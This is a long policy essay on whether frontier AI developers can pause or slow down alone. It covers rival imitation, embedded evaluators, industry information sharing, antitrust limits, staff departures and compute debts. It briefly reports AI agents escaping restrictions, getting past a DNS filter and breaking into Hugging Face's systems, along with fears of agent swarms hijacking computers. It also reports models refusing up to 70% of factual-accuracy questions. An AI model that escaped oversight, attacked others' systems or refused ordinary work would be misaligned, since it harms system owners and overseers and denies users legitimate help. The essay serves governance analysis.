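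A reader of StanislavKrym's post about the announcement asked whether Anthropic had stopped anything at all. Developers alternate between pretraining models and the later stages that turn them into useful products. If Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models, it might have planned to spend December on the later stages anyway, and could present an ordinary gap as a sacrifice. Another reader replied that an insider would probably expose such a deception. That is reasonable for an outright lie, since many employees would know when the run had been due to start, but less reassuring if the schedule was already slipping for technical reasons. Anthropic could resolve most of the doubt by showing its original plan to an outside evaluator.

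A third reader, Roger Dearnaley, defended Anthropic, citing the staff it had moved and its security work. But he said that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic could delay for six weeks and lose little ground to its main American rival. The decision would then be closer to two companies slowing down in turn than to one stopping alone, and it would be weak evidence of what a company does when stopping means losing the lead.

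Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, is sceptical of Anthropic's record more generally. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. OpenAI paused after its agents had broken into other people's systems or escaped their restrictions, when carrying on would have brought legal and political trouble. If Anthropic's account is accurate, its delay is the better example of voluntary restraint, because no incident forced it.

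The sceptics are right that delays this short can't settle whether a long unilateral pause would be useless or harmful. For the same reason, a developer can't cite them as proof that rivals would seize the lead. But they do count against the broader claim that competition prevents a company from slowing down by itself. Amodei said earlier in 2026 that Anthropic could not slow down unilaterally, yet by the end of November it had delayed its next model without waiting for others to agree. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Since a six-week delay proved feasible, he would need a separate argument, with figures for Anthropic's lead and costs, to show that a six-month delay is not.

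## Whether one developer's restraint spreads to its rivals

Rivals may respond to a cautious developer by taking its place or by copying it. Amodei's case for staying at the frontier depends on copying, because Anthropic can make other companies' models safer only if those companies adopt its practices. Copying would also make a lone pause more useful, since some rivals might slow down too. Written safety frameworks and embedded outside evaluators are good test cases for copying because Anthropic pioneered both and other developers have since promised to adopt them.

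### How a first mover might change its rivals

In a race to the top, one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and "market-like forces" then push the others to adopt it. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Several forces could push companies to follow. A company that adopts a practice and stays competitive proves that its rivals can do the same. Job candidates and customers may prefer that company. Legislators can copy a policy that already works, and companies that already follow it have less reason to object. Journalists can ask the other companies why they haven't adopted it, which is embarrassing if they have no good answer.

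Amodei's own evidence comes from recruiting. He wrote that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few people have said this, he wrote, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X.

The story reflects well on the company Amodei runs, and he names no practice, rival or date. A rival could also become interested in a practice without adopting it. And since the recruits pass on the message at their new employer's request, a rival can't easily tell how much X mattered to them. The effect is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers, but the companies that lost the candidates could best confirm it. Without their accounts, outsiders can look at which practices rivals adopted, how soon, and in what form.

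Amodei also thinks the leading company has the most influence of this kind, but that other companies have some. If he is right, a developer that fell from first place to second during a pause would keep part of its influence, which weakens the premise that stopping means giving it up.

### Written safety frameworks

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind. The company defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require, and said it would pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments to publish frameworks too.

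In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic with comparable frameworks by early 2026. Including Anthropic, that makes 12, so at least four of the 16 companies that had promised such a framework still lacked one almost two years later. Legislators also drew on the frameworks when they wrote California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules for advanced models. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

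The companies might have written such documents anyway. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before it hosted an AI summit in November 2023, and governments obtained the promises in Seoul. This pressure probably explains why so many companies published them. Anthropic's influence is clearer in the content, since many companies modelled their frameworks on its policy, according to Williams and Freund.

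In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the most demanding part of that policy, the promise to pause, arguing that it would fall behind if others did not make the same sacrifice. Williams and Freund thought this made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, although they had already doubted that it would pause. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They were writing within weeks of the change, so this was a forecast, but it points to a weakness in the race to the top, since companies that adopt a leader's commitments may also follow when it weakens them.

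The new laws do little to restore what Anthropic removed. A large developer in California must publish a framework and follow it, but the developer still decides most of its requirements.

At the same time, Anthropic began publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some that only its staff can use, and explains why the company went ahead. Williams and Freund hoped that others would copy this, and noted that no other frontier company was doing it in a structured way. But Anthropic had announced the reports only weeks before, so its rivals had had little time to copy them.

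### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo, which tests models for deception, had an interest in the change to embedded evaluators because it hoped to become one.

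At 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay committing Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access" and calling on governments to make other frontier companies do the same. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m. Altman went furthest of the three, saying that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access and that pacing had been a main topic inside the company for weeks (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

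No other practice in this history drew a matching promise from a rival so quickly. But Altman had other reasons to make one. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack, and the company had already let two outside evaluators investigate it. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress wanted to act. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The attack and the election explain why OpenAI needed to promise something that September, but not why it made its promise of employee-like access within three hours of Anthropic's, so Anthropic's pledge probably did affect what OpenAI offered.

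Politicians then took up the idea. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A Reuters/Ipsos poll had just found that 55% of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page pact as deliberately light-touch and a way to formalise self-regulation.

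Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including xAI's owner, SpaceX, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Within twelve weeks, one company's pledge had become a dated commitment by six. However, an auditor may see far less than an evaluator with an employee's access, so the six have not all agreed to do what Anthropic did.

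### How closely OpenAI matched the pledge

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, and the research groups Goodfire and Transluce as its four assessors. Its terms differ from Anthropic's in several ways.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Set separately for each assessment |
| Scale | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff for four months; a six-week pilot for Transluce |
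| Publication | METR publishes its conclusions, and Anthropic can redact confidential information | Assessors publish, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' complaints that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, thought the company was quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise".

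Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord spread the practice to more companies but may also have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet. Developers who want rivals to match their best practice should consider this risk before signing a weaker joint agreement.

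OpenAI did copy some of the substance. According to Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

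Anthropic's own arrangement has limits too. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), replied in a letter that the missing information could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

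A few days after the pledge, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) objected to the whole arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR's redacted report partly supports this criticism, because Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. The report still gave outsiders an estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up, which they could not have made themselves.

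### How well companies keep voluntary promises

These two histories involve a handful of companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a wider test, which scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from them. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The study divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no measures and gave a company a point for each one only if documents the company had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

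The signatories scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Apple 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspected that the promises suited the first group's existing business better. If so, the later signatories joined without changing their conduct as much as the agreement required. But several of them build few models of their own, so some of the commitments hardly applied to them.

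The individual measures are more revealing than the totals.

| What the company had published evidence of | Companies out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reporting what its models can do | 16 |
| Belonging to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Belonging to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Testing for every area of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
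| Running a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

All 16 companies earned the point for forum membership by joining the same government consortium, but far fewer could show that members of a forum shared information about dangers.

The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its company scores imply the lower figure.) Yet for each of the three security measures, at least one company had shown that it was possible. This suggests that showing a practice is possible isn't enough to make it spread.

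The study's scores probably understate compliance on security more than on anything else, because a company may protect its weights well without disclosing how. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the promises changed companies' behaviour or the companies would have done the same things anyway. They recommended that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they had done differently.

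### What rivals copy

Developers have readily copied one another's documents and memberships, but they have copied expensive protections much less. Even Anthropic, which believes in a race to the top, reduced its commitment to the most expensive ones. Its 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop theft by a foreign state, but does not require Anthropic to do so alone. Anthropic does promise a significant effort to match a rival that has more effective protections, but only if it can do so at a similar cost.

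Cost and visibility don't fully explain which practices companies adopt. A bounty for reporting flaws in a company's systems is easy to publicise and costs little compared with training a model. But half of the companies that Wang and colleagues assessed scored zero on the bounty commitment, and the average score was 34%. A bounty invites outsiders to find faults that the company might prefer to keep quiet. Embedded evaluators also look for such faults, on a larger scale, and OpenAI accepted them but restricted whom they could talk to. Companies seem to resist practices that reduce their control over what outsiders learn, even when those practices are cheap.

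A long pause would be a much bigger sacrifice than a framework or a team of evaluators, so the spread of those practices is poor evidence that rivals would copy a pause. The best opportunity to test this came on 12 September, when David Sacks, a former Trump official who opposes slowing down, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. OpenAI paused eight days later, but did so because an agent had escaped. Anthropic's six-week delay came in November, and by early December rivals had had only a few days to respond. Rivals may do something in response to a pause, but less than the leader, as in the experiments where one player contributed first.

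The same evidence also weakens the case for continuing at full speed. Anthropic influenced its rivals by publishing a policy and opening its offices to evaluators, and the on-time release of its next model didn't cause either practice to spread. Anthropic could have done both during a three-month pause in training, though not if it had shut down entirely.

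## Sharing safety findings with rivals instead of pausing alone

A developer that finds a danger can tell its rivals about it. If each company then spends two weeks on the same repair, nobody's lead changes. Szilard tried something similar in 1939 when he asked other physicists to delay publishing their fission research, but Joliot-Curie published anyway, largely because he did not trust the others to wait.

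Sharing safety findings only partly addresses the premise that rivals will continue. It helps if they would continue because they don't know about the danger, but not if they know and still continue because they think the risk is worth taking or expect everyone else to go on.

### What a warning can change

Companies can act on some safety findings without pausing development. For example, a rival that learns how OpenAI's agent got past a DNS filter in September can check its own filters without delaying a model.

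To make a rival stop, a warning has to raise the rival's estimate of the danger. In the two-developer example from the section on game theory, the optimist put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if one company continued alone. It would gain by breaking a mutual pause unless it put that risk above 13.3%. To raise its estimate that far, the evidence would have to be about three times as likely to be found if continuing alone leads to catastrophe as if it doesn't.

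Even then, the optimist might not pause. Suppose it now believes the risk is 15% if one company continues and 20% if both do. With the same payoffs, it should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 72% likely to pause too. If it instead believes the risks are 20% and 40%, it should pause whatever its rival does. So a very alarming finding could be enough by itself, but after a moderately alarming one, the company would also need to trust its rival to pause.

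Rivals may also discount a warning from a competitor that would benefit if they slowed down. The warning is more believable if the developer sending it stops its own work, so sharing findings may work better alongside a pause than in place of one.

### What companies have told one another

The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

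- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or tamper with a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or acting autonomously

By May 2026 the Forum's members were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This excludes xAI and every Chinese developer, including Zhipu and Moonshot, whose open-weight models are among the strongest. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies.

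Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety protocols, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year, but names no company, model or change.

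The agreement permits members to use the information only for listed purposes, which include improving tests, safeguards, threat detection and internal safety policies. After a warning, a company could presumably delay a model under its own safety policy, but coordinating schedules is not on the list.

The Frontier Model Forum has also published a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks and is taking comments on it until 21 December 2026. Under the scale, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to find and to use. A common scale should make it harder for one company to dismiss a flaw that another considers serious. But it measures failures of safeguards, so developers could not use it to judge how close they are to the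 kind of danger line that mattered so much in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than OpenAI's o3 to help with misuse, including by giving instructions for making drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also refused to answer up to 70% of the time on tests of factual accuracy.

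Both companies tested only models that were already public, so neither could catch a danger before release. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, and it did not mention changing any plans because of them. Its next model, GPT-5, did better on several of the same problems, but OpenAI partly credited its own training technique. The companies had relaxed some safeguards for the tests, and a rival can test a model this way only while its owner allows it. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests, following a dispute over terms of use.

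### Public reports and government hotlines

Developers can also publish their findings, so that anyone, including companies outside the Forum, can read them. Anthropic's Risk Reports and the 2026 accounts of escaped agents are examples. But before publishing, companies remove details that they might have shared with a few trusted engineers at other companies.

The Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, in which a company usually tells an authority about something that has already gone wrong. A regulator may therefore learn of an incident that other developers never hear about. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if joining an information-sharing group exposes them to reporting duties. Companies have an interest in making this argument, but it is plausible. Regulators could reduce the problem by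 exempting early warnings from penalties while still requiring reports of serious incidents.

In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei applauded. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* had earlier described the realistic outcome as "somewhere to report an incident and be believed". Even that modest outcome could be valuable if an escaped American agent attacked a Chinese network and Beijing had to decide whether Washington had ordered the attack.

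A hotline between governments would help Moonshot learn from OpenAI's findings only if officials passed them on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless they have agencies able to evaluate models and authorise a response. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommended a modest exchange of technical practices, with senior officials and technical experts in the same delegations and export controls left out of the talks. Such an exchange might help Chinese developers fix problems, but it would not by itself give them a reason to slow down.

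### What a finding gives away

A report of a failure can also reveal a capability or a method. In 1939, physicists could read the same paper on neutrons as a warning or as encouragement to start a weapons programme. The release of o1 likewise showed competitors that its approach was worth pursuing.

| What a developer shares | How it helps a rival's safety work | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
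| A jailbreak | The rival can test and repair its own model | A working attack, if it leaks |
| A test for deception | The rival can run it on its own models | Very little |
| A result showing that a model can attack networks unaided | The rival can prepare safeguards | That the capability is within reach |
| The training method that caused a fault | The rival can avoid the fault | Part of the recipe for the model |
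| The dates of coming training runs | The rival can plan a joint delay | The developer's position in the race |

The lower rows are the most awkward. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that knew one another's capabilities could take more risks than teams that knew only their own. Yet companies that want to slow down together need roughly this information to check that the others are complying. Anthropic had the same worry about rivals when it redacted much of METR's evidence on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

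The Forum's limits on use only partly solve the problem. A member can promise not to put a finding into a product, but its researchers will still know that a method works. Giving sensitive details to an outside evaluator would be safer. The evaluator could tell other developers which fault to look for without revealing how the first company's model reached its level of capability. This would work well for a flaw in a test environment, but badly when the training method itself causes the dangerous behaviour, because the warning would be useless without details of the method.

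### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They assess most others under the "rule of reason", weighing each agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

Under antitrust law, an exchange of safety test results is usually easier to defend than an agreement to delay products. After an exchange, each company still decides alone what to build and when to sell it, and customers may get a safer product. A joint delay makes customers wait for products that competition would have brought them sooner. The delay's main benefit, a lower chance of disaster, is also hard to count under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978),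 the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was harmful. A company that defended a joint delay by saying that AI competition is too dangerous at full speed would be making a similar argument.

This case came up in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), for which the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow AI. One expert thought the ruling arguably stops agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Another thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Most of the experts opposed a special exemption and wanted agency guidance instead, such as business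 review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described.

Sharing information can break the law too. In April 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, warned AI companies about unlawful "information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* reports that several state attorneys general want courts to consider the structure of the market, the nature of the information and its actual effects. Under that approach, courts would examine frontier AI closely because it has so few competitors. Sharing information about a jailbreak would probably be fairly easy to defend. Sharing release dates and computing budgets would be much harder to defend, and companies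 would need to exchange both to arrange a joint slowdown.

Companies have had little official guidance on how far antitrust law lets them cooperate. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). The uncertainty seems to have had some effect. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may limit joint testing of unreleased models, and a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure how much they could lawfully tell one another about rivals copying their models.

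In September 2026 Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without legal risk from the discussions themselves. By October, companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown could also protect the leading companies from competition, but it is a stronger objection to the broad exemption than to the narrow waiver.

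*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be using some of that room. They plan to launch a standards body by early 2027 that would reportedly set rules for testing models before release and reporting incidents. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

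Even public statements carry some legal risk. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The companies can argue that each made its own decision. Still, the suit gives lawyers a reason to prefer that a company describe a danger plainly rather than announce that it will slow down if its rivals do.

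An American waiver like Amodei's would not protect companies from European law, and they have no European equivalent to request. Until 2004, companies could ask the European Commission to exempt a particular agreement. They now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits to consumers and technical progress justify its limits on competition. Constantin noted that the Commission's only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Exchanging test results would still be easier to justify under European law than a joint delay.

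Competition law does not normally prevent a developer from pausing by itself or publishing a safety finding. A company that blames competition law for its failure to coordinate should therefore say what information it wanted to exchange with rivals and whether it has asked the authorities about doing so.

### Whether a warning has changed a rival's plans

No public record shows that a developer delayed a training run or a release because of a finding another developer shared privately. The Forum keeps its exchanges confidential, so there may be cases outsiders don't know about.

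The nearest public case is the Hugging Face break-in, which Amodei gave in September as one of two reasons for deciding that AI companies had to slow down. The other was how quickly AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. In the same essay, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and 11 weeks later it delayed its next pretraining run.

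A rival's failure therefore seems to have influenced Anthropic's plans. But that failure was an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, not a test result that OpenAI had quietly shared. Anthropic had also found similar, less severe incidents of its own. The case suggests that a visible accident can persuade a rival that was already worried, but it does not show that an early warning would have done so.

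Zhipu's conduct, however, suggests that a warning may not stop a rival. It released GLM-5.3 for anyone to download about five months after Anthropic publicly announced its own exploit-building model and limited who could use it, so Zhipu had access to the warning. More detailed information might have helped Zhipu build better safeguards, but ignorance of the danger probably wasn't why it went ahead.

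The Forum could provide better evidence without revealing secrets by publishing how many warnings its members received each year, and how many led a member to repair, retrain or delay a model.

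## Whether staff and investors leave a developer that slows down

A developer that pauses has to keep its researchers and pay its bills until it starts again. If it can't, even a pause of a few months could do lasting damage. Researchers who want to build the most advanced models might join a rival, customers might switch to a better product, and investors might stop funding it. The developer would then have less to spend on safety work and less influence over other companies. OpenAI's founders decided early on that they needed a for-profit company to attract top researchers and raise enough money to compete, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

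### Where departing researchers go

A paused developer should worry more about losing researchers to a rival than to a university or a government testing agency, because only the rival would use them to speed up its capability research. Tadepalli's formula for software progress gives a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose a tenth of a developer's researchers join one rival of the same size. The rival's research then goes about 5% faster, so it gains about five days over a three-month pause and nearly three weeks over a year. The developer's research is about 6% slower once it resumes. If the same people leave the field instead, the developer's research slows by the same amount, but no rival's research speeds up.

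The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, but a few are worth far more than the average. In 2024 Google brought back De Freitas and Shazeer, the engineers who had quit over its unreleased chatbot, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. A rival could exploit a pause by making similarly tempting offers. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) puts the salaries that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers at eight or nine figures.

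The best-known retention figures predate the delays of 2026. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff two years after hiring them, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic's reputation for caution evidently didn't drive people away, but the company was also growing fast and building some of the best models, so these figures can't show how many would have stayed if it had stopped development.

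### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman as chief executive, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, quit. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in *Harvard Law* that nearly all of the 770 staff threatened to leave. The board gave way, and Altman returned within five days.

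Besides being loyal to Altman, the staff had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Nobody can tell how many would have signed the letter threatening to leave if their shares had been worthless.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified about the crisis in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Courthouse News reported that he had feared a mass departure. He tried to hire Altman and Brockman, partly to stop them from starting a new AI company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. He and his colleagues also discussed 14 possible directors for OpenAI if Altman returned and vetoed at least two, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella called this input "suggestions".

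The board could legally dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make anyone work for his successor. The staff's threat to leave was credible because Microsoft could hire them all at once and supply the computing power they needed. If a developer's staff opposed a pause as strongly as OpenAI's staff opposed the dismissal, and another company made them the same offer, the pause might end within a week.

But the OpenAI board had not ordered a pause. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, testified that they acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, not on any single act (Robertson and Lopatto, The Verge, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that another director, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. Altman told the court that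 the board gave him almost no reason beyond saying he had not been forthcoming (Quartz, 2026).

OpenAI's employees were defending a popular leader against a dismissal that nobody had properly explained. They might react differently if their own chief executive proposed a three-month pause, showed them the evidence and said what would end the pause. They also never had to carry out their threat to move to Microsoft. That move was attractive because everyone else was going too, whereas a researcher who leaves a paused company may have to go alone.

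Gioino was reporting on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who argue that the board achieved the opposite of what it wanted. Altman stayed, the safety-minded directors lost their seats, and prominent safety researchers later left. Fried thinks safety suffered overall, but that depends on how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had done nothing, which is hard to know. The case does suggest that directors who want a pause should persuade the staff before they announce it.

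### People who leave because a developer is too fast

Developers also lose people by going too fast. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, after disagreeing with its leaders about how to develop AI responsibly, and founded Anthropic.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI, calling its culture "broken". On 8 October Yoshua Bengio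 published an essay urging staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

These are a handful of people at companies with thousands of employees. They are also easier to notice than people who leave for the opposite reason, because a researcher who resigns in protest has good reason to say so publicly, while one who is bored by a slowdown can quietly take a job at a competitor. We therefore can't tell from public records which kind of departure is more common. But developers also lose staff by continuing at full speed, so a fair estimate of how many people a developer would lose by pausing should subtract those the pause would persuade to stay.

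Anthropic may have lost more capability work than safety work when Coxon left, since he trained models. If safety researchers follow Bengio's advice and leave, they might embarrass a company or slow it down, but a larger share of the remaining staff would favour speed. That could make a later attempt to pause harder, given how much power OpenAI's employees turned out to have. Bengio's case is strongest for people who have little influence inside their company, and weaker for someone like Hubinger, who leads a research team.

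Departures can also create new competitors. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly out of caution, and six years later their company is one of OpenAI's closest competitors. A researcher who leaves to start another frontier developer may speed up AI more than one who moves to an existing rival.

### Paying for computing power during a pause

AI companies sign contracts for chips and data centres years ahead, and they still owe the payments if they pause. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations running to 2045, mostly for computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. Much like debt, these commitments require fixed payments however much the company earns.

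According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for cloud capacity as they deliver it, whether or not Anthropic uses it. Google's share is $121.3 billion, so if Anthropic paused alone, it would still be paying Google, one of the rivals best placed to overtake it.

Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but its customers can leave at any time, which would squeeze the company's profits if demand weakened (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

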